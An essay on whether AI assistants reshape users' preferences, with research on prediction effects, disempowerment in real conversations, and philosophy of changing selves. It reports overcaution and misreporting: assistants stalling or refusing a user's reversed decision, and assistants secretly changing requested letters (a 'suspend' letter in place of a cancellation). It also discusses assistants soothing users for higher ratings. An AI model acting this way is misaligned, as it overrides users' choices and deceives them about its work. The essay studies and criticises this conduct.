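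The argument for taking both boxes is that Box A gives her a dollar more, whatever Box B contains. The argument for taking only Box B is that her choice is evidence about what the AI predicted. If the AI is usually right, people who take only Box B usually find $3 in it, and people who take both usually leave with $1. Philosophers still disagree about which argument is correct, so taking only Box B is not clearly a mistake.

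Four studies with 1,305 participants used this game or stories with the same structure. In one study, 41% of players took only Box B when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In a larger study, between 42% and 45% took only Box B with the AI, compared with 15.3% with a random device. Across the two studies, the AI's supposed prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the sure dollar by 3.39. Naito and Shirado conclude that more than 40% of participants treated the AI as an authority on their own behaviour.

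The paper also reports that this reduced earnings by between 10.7% and 42.9%. About 43% of players gave up $1, so the average loss was 43 cents compared with always taking both boxes. That is 10.7% of the $4 available if Box B was full, and 42.9% of the $1 available if it was empty. But roughly 18% of the players facing a random device also left the dollar, so the AI's supposed prediction accounts for only about 25 of the 43 cents.

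The AI in these studies did not actually make predictions. In the first study, the researchers had programmed it to assume that everyone would take only Box B. Players nevertheless thought, on average, that it would be right about 62% of the time. That isn't quite enough to justify leaving the dollar, even on the second argument. If the AI is right with probability *p*, taking only Box B brings 3*p* dollars on average and taking both brings 4 − 3*p*, so taking only Box B is better only when *p* is above two thirds. Some players no doubt thought the AI was more accurate than that, but those who left the dollar were not noticeably more confident in it than those who took the dollar.

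For one group, a chatbot first asked eight rounds of personal questions, described the player's character and said it knew what they would do next. This made no difference. After the conversation, 42% took only Box B, compared with 45% of those who had no such conversation. In the stories, a human expert's prediction had a somewhat larger effect than an AI's. The influence seems to come from what people believe about predictors, whether or not the predictor knows anything.

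The influence can also last through repeated play. In another study, the AI predicted in all five rounds that one group of players would take both boxes, whatever they did. After each round, the players saw whether the prediction had been right. More of them took both boxes as the rounds went on, which made the predictions more accurate. In the last round, 30.6% still took only Box B, although it had been empty every time. That was twice the share in the earlier study with a random device.

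All of this evidence comes from single choices that were either imaginary or involved only a few dollars. It still gives Alice's assistant another reason not to tell her "You will give in", because hearing that might make her more likely to give in, even if the assistant has no evidence that she will.

### Acting on an old picture of the user

An assistant can also change what happens without changing users' minds, because it writes messages and places orders for them. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) studied assistants that set aside a user's latest instruction because it conflicts with what they have learned about the user. Yang calls this "relational schema lock-in". The assistant holds users to an earlier pattern, which can keep a change of mind from taking effect.

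Yang first had six models each spend ten rounds discussing with a simulated executive whether he had been right to remove an employee. The executive then reversed the position they had reached and asked for a letter or announcement to carry out the new decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually asked him to explain himself first and wrote the document in only 4 of 45 trials, while GPT-5.5 wrote it every time. When Yang made the same requests without the earlier discussion, the five models in that test wrote all 130 documents, so the discussion had affected whether models complied. In a further test, a founder decided during the conversation to keep her company private and asked for an email telling the board. In 36 of 90 trials, the model wrote an email announcing a delay instead.

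Some of this resistance might be good advice, since the executive had dropped a considered view without giving a reason. But a model can raise a concern and still write the letter as asked. Changing the letter is much harder to defend, because the user may not notice.

Yang then tested how people respond, using 360 participants and a scripted assistant. Participants imagined investing $10,000 in a start-up and worked with the assistant on a letter recommending it to others. When a major investor pulled out, they all chose to withdraw their money and asked for a cancellation letter. For some participants, the assistant wrote a letter that only *suspended* the investment, and it did not tell them about the change.

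Of the 60 people who received this letter, 45 (75%) sent it, and 11 of those 45 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. People did not find this assistant pushier than one that wrote the letter they had asked for. When the assistant openly questioned the decision, every letter people sent was the right one, but between 47% and 60% sent a letter, compared with 88% when it complied.

The effect on people's intentions is harder to interpret. Even when the assistant did exactly what they asked, 43% later said they would prefer to suspend the investment, so the story itself must have made many of them waver. With the altered letter, 70% said so. Yang asked about intentions only after people had acted, so some may have adjusted their answers to fit the letter they had just sent.

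The study clearly shows a change in single actions. If Alice asks for a burger and the assistant puts her usual grilled chicken in the basket, she may confirm the order without looking. Persuasion experiments would miss this kind of influence.

### What happens in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* examines 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. It defines a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes the user's beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less her own, or her actions less faithful to her values. A changed habit or a lost skill counts only if it has one of these effects.

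A transcript rarely shows a user's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They had another Claude model grade each conversation. An assistant that confirms a user's delusion has severe potential to distort her beliefs. A user who says she trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance risks losing her own judgement of what matters, and one who lets it make decisions in many parts of her life risks acting against her values.

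Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

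A few conversations revealed harm that had already happened. About 0.048% showed a user adopting a false belief, and 0.018% showed a user acting against their own values. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, and immediately regretted it because it did not sound like them. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following advice may never return to report it. Of the three kinds of harm, distorted value judgements are the closest to lasting preferences. The researchers found no clear case of these, but single conversations would seldom reveal one.

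The researchers also examined a separate set of conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. Ratings were lower than average where users had acted against their values, probably because many of them already regretted it. Users seem to rate harmful conversations highly unless they notice the harm.

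This is evidence that real users sometimes reward such replies, which is part of what Williams and colleagues lacked. It doesn't prove that users liked the replies for their harmful element. People who come for comfort may rate everything more highly, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

Companies also do not usually train on raw ratings alone. The researchers tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score replies during training, using 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. Choosing the replies that this model scored highest did not much change how common such answers were. This suggests that ordinary training does not strongly encourage assistants to disempower people, but does not discourage it either.

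### The study nobody has run

None of this research shows whether an assistant changes what people want over months or years. The longest experiment here lasted eight weeks and measured opinions on one policy. The data on real use cover only single conversations, so they can't show how a user changed or what she would have been like without the assistant.

A better study would last at least a year and randomly assign people to use an assistant that remembers them, the same assistant without a memory, or no assistant. In the first two groups, some people would use an assistant trained on users' ratings, and others would use one whose training didn't reward it for changing users. Comparing the groups would show whether knowing users and having an incentive to change them have a larger effect on people together than either has alone.

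At the start, researchers would record what each person wants and which changes she would welcome. Alice might say she would like to enjoy vegetables but would not want to stop caring about her blood pressure. The researchers would later test her preferences away from the assistant, for example by letting her spend a food voucher in an ordinary shop. They would test her again six months after she stopped using the assistant, to separate lasting tastes from habits that depend on its reminders. They would also need to ask what she believes, because someone who buys less salt after learning about her arteries may have the same underlying wants as before.

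Suppose that people whose assistants both remembered them and trained on their ratings came to want whatever earned those assistants high scores. If this shift was clearly larger than in the other groups, lasted after the assistant was gone, and went in directions people had said they would not welcome, the worry about lasting preferences would be well founded. If the groups ended up almost the same, the worry would be much weaker for assistants of that kind, but showing this would require a very large study. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two groups requires about 6,300 people in each, though adjusting for their earlier answers would reduce the number.

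Even that could miss the pattern Williams and colleagues found in their simulations. If an assistant shifted 2% of its users by one standard deviation and didn't affect the rest, the average would move by only 0.02 standard deviations, less than the tiny effect of eight weeks of covert argument about basic income. To detect this, researchers would have to identify the people most at risk before the study began, recruit enough of them, and report their results separately.

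## Which preferences count when a person's preferences change

Suppose researchers had run all of these studies and Alice's assistant could predict her perfectly. It would know what she wanted when she set her food rule, what she wants tonight, and what she will want next year depending on how it treats her. It would still have to choose which of these preferences to serve. Carroll and colleagues' model assumes that the designer knows every reward function a person could come to have and what leads to each. They still find no neat way to choose between these reward functions, so they attribute the difficulty to the fact that preferences change rather than to our uncertainty about them.

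Some preference changes are easy to handle because the new preference is better informed. If Alice stops ordering a curry because she has learned that it contains peanuts, to which she is allergic, the assistant should follow her new preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues contrast this with genuine value change, in which someone drifts, decides to live differently or is transformed by an experience. In those cases, neither the old preferences nor the new ones are better informed.

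### The poet who would hate poetry

Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In their version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to hate it.

In the paper, the unhappy poet scores his life at −10 a step. To complete the example, suppose that a step is a year, that ambitious Derek would give each year of poetry 10, and that both versions of him would give a year without poetry 0. Ambitious Derek would then score ten years of poetry at 100, and the poet would score them at −100.

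An assistant that serves Derek's first wish therefore turns him into someone who rejects the result. It also has to keep encouraging him for ten years while he wishes it would stop. If it leaves him alone to spare the unhappy poet, it disappoints Derek as he is now to protect a future self who will never exist.

Derek may want to write poetry more than he wants to be happy, so a better forecast might not change his mind. People who think a good life is one that feels good to live will want the assistant to leave him alone, while those who think achievement can be worth misery may want it to encourage him.

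Waiting to ask Derek at the end doesn't help either. If we judge everything by his final preferences, the best policy in this example is to encourage him until just before the end and then stop. Presumably he then gives up poetry, starts longing for it again, and looks back with approval on years he hated.

### Why later approval is weak evidence

A person's later gratitude doesn't show that an unwelcome intervention was justified, because a successful manipulator changes the standards by which the person judges what happened. People often defend such interventions by saying "You'll thank me later", and sometimes they are right, but Alice also thanks the assistant after it has soothed away her worries.

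Alice's later approval is weaker evidence of good advice the more often manipulated people also approve. Suppose 90% of people who receive good advice are later glad of it. If only 45% of manipulated people are glad, Alice's approval doubles the odds that the assistant advised her well. If 90% of them are glad, her approval doesn't change the odds. The most skilful manipulators leave the most people glad, so later approval is least useful for detecting them.

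One of Kanwal and Tran's five constraints, "reflective endorsement", concerns later approval. It limits how dissatisfied a person may be with what happened, judged by her preferences at the end. Alice, once soothed, would easily meet it. Their separate limit on total influence might still rule out the soothing, but then her protection would come from that limit rather than from her approval.

One possible fix is to require that the person approve of the change in advance. This isn't enough, because Derek would gladly approve of becoming a poet. The requirement can also block good changes. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, gives the example of Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. Huck would probably have said no if someone had asked him beforehand whether he wanted to become a person who would do that.

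Another test is whether the person approves of the change after learning how it came about. The company could tell Alice that its assistant soothed her because relaxed users give higher ratings. She might be furious, and then the test would have worked. But if a year of soothing has left her unable to take health worries seriously, she may read the whole record and find it funny, because she is judging it by values that the assistant gave her.

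Meta-preferences look more promising, because they are preferences about how one's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a richer model could let people score a move from one set of preferences to another. Suppose Alice says that she never wants to stop worrying about her health. Two years later the worry has become a disorder, and she weighs every meal and no longer eats with friends. Her meta-preference now counts against treatment. If she may revise it, the assistant has to decide whether the revision is genuine, even though the assistant may have influenced the revision too.

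A change that passed all of these tests would probably be fine. Derek, Huck and the anxious Alice each fail at least one, and it is not obvious that the assistant should treat the three failures alike.

### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that the usual advice to pick whatever you expect to value most doesn't work for some choices. Her best-known example is having a first child. Suppose Alice is deciding whether to have one. She can't know what it is like to love her own child until she has one, so she can't use her imagination to work out how much she would value being a parent. Having a child may also change what she cares about, so she may later judge motherhood by different values from the ones she has while deciding.

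In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use Paul's argument to criticize assistants that hold people to their current values. Such an assistant might steer Alice away from experiences that often change people.

A good predictor could help with part of Paul's problem. Alice might learn from it that women much like her rate their lives at 8 out of 10 after having a child, which could help her just as another woman's report helped the speed daters. But those women based their ratings on values they had acquired as mothers. Alice may believe the forecast completely and still not want to become a contented person who has lost interest in the work she now loves.

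Register, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices*, propose using digital life models for decisions of this kind. These would be personalised AI simulations of how someone's life might unfold under different conditions. Alice could run one with and without a child, and learn how likely various outcomes were and how much subjective value she could expect from each. They argue that this could in principle make such decisions more rational and more authentic. They leave open whether anyone can build such a model, given how hard it is to model a person's psychology, her interaction with her surroundings, and changes in her values. They also warn about privacy, cultural bias and the risk of improperly shaping the decision.

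The doubts about feasibility are serious because today's digital twins predict individuals poorly on unfamiliar questions, and having a first child is a very unfamiliar experience.

A perfect model would still need to state whose subjective value it was reporting. For Derek, averaging the scores of 10 and −10 would give 0, the same score as a year without poetry, and hide the conflict he has to resolve. The model should show him both scores and identify which version of him gives each. Even then, how it presents the two lives could sway him.

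### Weighing past, present and future selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argued in 2019 that a person whose values change over time should choose by weighing and combining the values of her past, present and expected future selves. Tomašev and colleagues report that he calls this the Aggregate Utility Solution. To evaluate an option, she multiplies the score each self gives it by that self's weight, then adds up the results.

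Suppose Alice is deciding whether to keep her food rule for the coming year. The scores are out of 10, and the weights are invented.

| Self | Weight | Keep the rule | Drop the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice when she set the rule | 0.2 | 8 | 2 |
| Alice tonight | 0.4 | 3 | 7 |
| Alice next year, if she is still worried | 0.4 | 8 | 2 |
| Alice next year, if the assistant has soothed her | 0.4 | 2 | 9 |

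Only one of the last two Alices will exist. If she is still worried next year, keeping the rule scores 1.6 + 1.2 + 3.2 = 6.0 and dropping it scores 4.0, so she should keep it. The answer depends heavily on the weights. If tonight's Alice had a weight of 0.8 and the other two had 0.1 each, dropping the rule would score 6.0 and keeping it would score 4.0. In Derek's case, the assistant should encourage him only if his ambitious self has more than half the weight.

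The assistant can also change the answer without changing the weights. If it soothes Alice, next year's Alice is the relaxed one, and dropping the rule now wins by 6.8 to 3.6. An assistant trained to maximise the weighted total would soothe her, because the best total is 6.8 if it does and 6.0 if it doesn't. Counting the preferences of future selves therefore gives the assistant a reason to create selves whose preferences are easy to satisfy. Pettigrew's proposal is about how a person should choose for herself, and it becomes riskier when applied by an adviser who can shape her future preferences.

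A designer could count only the preferences of the future selves who would exist if the assistant did nothing, but this again raises the problem of defining what doing nothing means.

Ignoring future selves has a cost too. An assistant that learns only from what Alice has wanted in the past gives her future selves no weight, and Tomašev and colleagues show how it could hold her back. In their model, *V* is what a user values and *M* is the assistant's estimate of it. At each step, the estimate moves part of the way towards the user, and the user moves part of the way towards the estimate:

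*M*<sub>t+1</sub> = *M*<sub>t</sub> + λ(*V*<sub>t</sub> − *M*<sub>t</sub>)

*V*<sub>t+1</sub> = *V*<sub>t</sub> + α(*M*<sub>t</sub> − *V*<sub>t</sub>)

Here λ is how fast the assistant learns and α is how strongly it influences the user. The full model also includes other people's influence, random exploration and learning from experience, which this example leaves out. Suppose a bad check-up raises Alice's concern for her health from 0 to 1 while the assistant's estimate of it is still 0. Her concern and the estimate then move toward each other and meet at λ/(λ + α). If λ is 0.1 and α is 0.2, she keeps only a third of her new concern. If the assistant learns four times as fast, she keeps two thirds. Nobody has measured these quantities in real users, but the equations show that an assistant can pull a person back toward her old preferences without any incentive to do so.

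Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' deeper objection is that weighting treats a person as a collection of moments and ignores what makes them one person. When Alice makes a promise, a plan or an apology, she does so on behalf of her whole life, not just who she is at that moment. This seems right about how people live, but it doesn't settle what the assistant should do when Alice's plans conflict. It suggests asking her to resolve the conflict instead of calculating an answer for her.

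### Advising the user she is or the one she hopes to become

Lang considers personalised AI advisers that help people live better by their own standards. Such an adviser would keep two models, one of the user as she is and one of the person she hopes to become, and would give advice that narrows the gap between them.

This runs into what he calls the anchoring problem. The adviser can "drop anchor" by holding the user to the values she started with, but then it may miss a real change in her. It can instead "chase the horizon" by adjusting to whatever she now says she values, but then it may go along with every lapse and whim. Her hopes may also be vague, contradictory or romantic. Derek's are probably romantic, and an adviser that simply narrowed the gap would make him a poet.

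In one of Lang's examples, a lapsed vegetarian is staying with a generous host who offers her a meat dish. The adviser reminds her that she hopes to be a vegetarian again, and she replies that that isn't who she wants to be. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, or she may have changed. She may also still hold the value but disown it because it has become inconvenient. "I never wanted that" suggests the adviser was mistaken about her, and "I no longer want that" suggests she has changed, but someone making excuses could say either.

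A user's choices may not show which of her preferences should count. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the questions over three to five sessions. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to the same question between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the question, and more often on the harder ones. Some people relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. An AI system should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell these apart from choices alone and also need people's reasons.

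Lang recommends that the adviser ask for those reasons through what he calls co-reasoning. The adviser asks the user what has changed and explains its doubts, which she can challenge. The more sudden, important and poorly explained the change, the more explanation it asks for before revising its models of her. It never vetoes her decision. Lang suggests that feeling she has betrayed herself is a sign of a lapse, while feeling distant from the old value is a sign of a real change. He admits that such signs can mislead, since Huck Finn felt guilty about helping Jim escape slavery.

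Suppose Alice cancels her food rule at 10:30 at night and, when the assistant asks why, answers "I just want a burger". The assistant should treat this as a probable lapse. If she cancels on a Sunday morning because her doctor is pleased with her results and the rule has made her miserable at family dinners, the assistant should accept that she has changed her mind.

Co-reasoning favours people who can explain themselves, and Lang leaves open how it would work for people with little insight into their motives. He also worries that a user who thinks the adviser knows her better than she does may accept a false description of herself and start to act as it describes. When the evidence is unclear, he would have the adviser leave its models of the user unchanged. That is reasonable for someone who only gives advice, but an assistant that enforces the food rule would follow the earlier Alice's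 preference whenever it was unsure.

### Judging the assistant by its role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for the right set of preferences. They would judge an assistant by norms suited to its role, as people judge a waiter or a piano teacher. A waiter shouldn't try to improve a customer's taste, but a piano teacher should try to improve a pupil's. Neither has to work out which version of the person is the real one.

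They argue that developers already train assistants partly in this way. The people who rate a model's replies usually judge whether each one is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether it suits their own lives. The assistant still has to learn what each user wants, but how it should help her is a separate question.

On this account, a good assistant is not too sure that it knows what a user wants, and is cautious about assuming that her preferences in one part of life apply in another. When options are hard to compare, it recognises this and helps her make an informed choice without claiming to know which is best. It lets her values grow through exploration, reflection, deliberate effort or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. It also takes other people's interests into account.

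This account handles Derek's case fairly well. His assistant would tell him that he would probably hate being a poet, help him find out more, and leave the decision to him. It wouldn't need to decide whether ten years of achievement outweigh ten years of misery.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the assistant to support only "normatively acceptable" ways of changing, but the dispute was about which ways are acceptable, and they leave that for society to decide. Until it does, a company could claim that soothing Alice was ordinary emotional support. An assistant also has several roles at once. Alice's assistant takes orders like a waiter and coaches her about her health, and those roles conflict over the burger.

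A defender can reply that medicine and teaching manage with incomplete norms, which people debate publicly and revise after bad cases. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues are cautiously hopeful because people often help one another acceptably without any theory of changing selves. The reply has some force, but AI assistants are new and mostly work with no one but the user watching, while professions developed their norms over generations and have colleagues, complaints and courts to help enforce them.

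### What could narrow the dispute

People who disagree about Derek could still agree to keep his options open. Another of Kanwal and Tran's constraints is that a system should give more priority to preserving someone's ability to shape her own future when it is unsure what she wants or finds that her wants conflict. Derek's assistant could help him write two days a week for a year while he keeps his job. He would learn something about life as a writer, and could easily stop if he hated it. Alice can't try having a child for a year, so the agreement would cover only changes that people can undo.

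They could also agree that when a user sets a rule, the assistant should ask how she may later cancel it. This ensures that she considers her later self when she sets the rule, though it doesn't prove that her earlier self deserves authority over the later one.

Researchers could test how well a person's later approval distinguishes open persuasion from hidden influence. They might recruit volunteers who agree in advance to let someone influence their taste in music by methods they will learn about only afterwards. The researchers would openly explain to half of them what to listen for, and would deliberately play the same music to the others when they were in a good mood. Both groups would say whether they were glad of the change, learn what the researchers had done, and answer again. If both groups approved equally often even after learning the method, approval would be useless for distinguishing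 the two kinds of influence. A clear difference would make it somewhat useful, at least for tastes as shallow as these.

Digital life models also need to be tested. Researchers could make forecasts for people who are about to become parents or change careers, seal them, and compare them a few years later with what those people say about their lives. The forecasts should be more accurate than a prediction based on the average report from similar people who had already made the same choice. This would test only forecasts of the lives that people went on to lead.

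Co-reasoning would be easier to check, because people often lapse and recover within weeks. An adviser could label each broken resolution as a lapse or a real change, and researchers could check a month later whether the person had returned to it. Until then, the adviser would have to withhold its labels from the person and avoid discussing the resolution.

Good results in all these tests would do little to settle the disagreement about whether an assistant should help Derek take up poetry if he could never go back. If he could go back, and hated poetry after trying it for a year, most people would let him stop, whatever he had wanted before.
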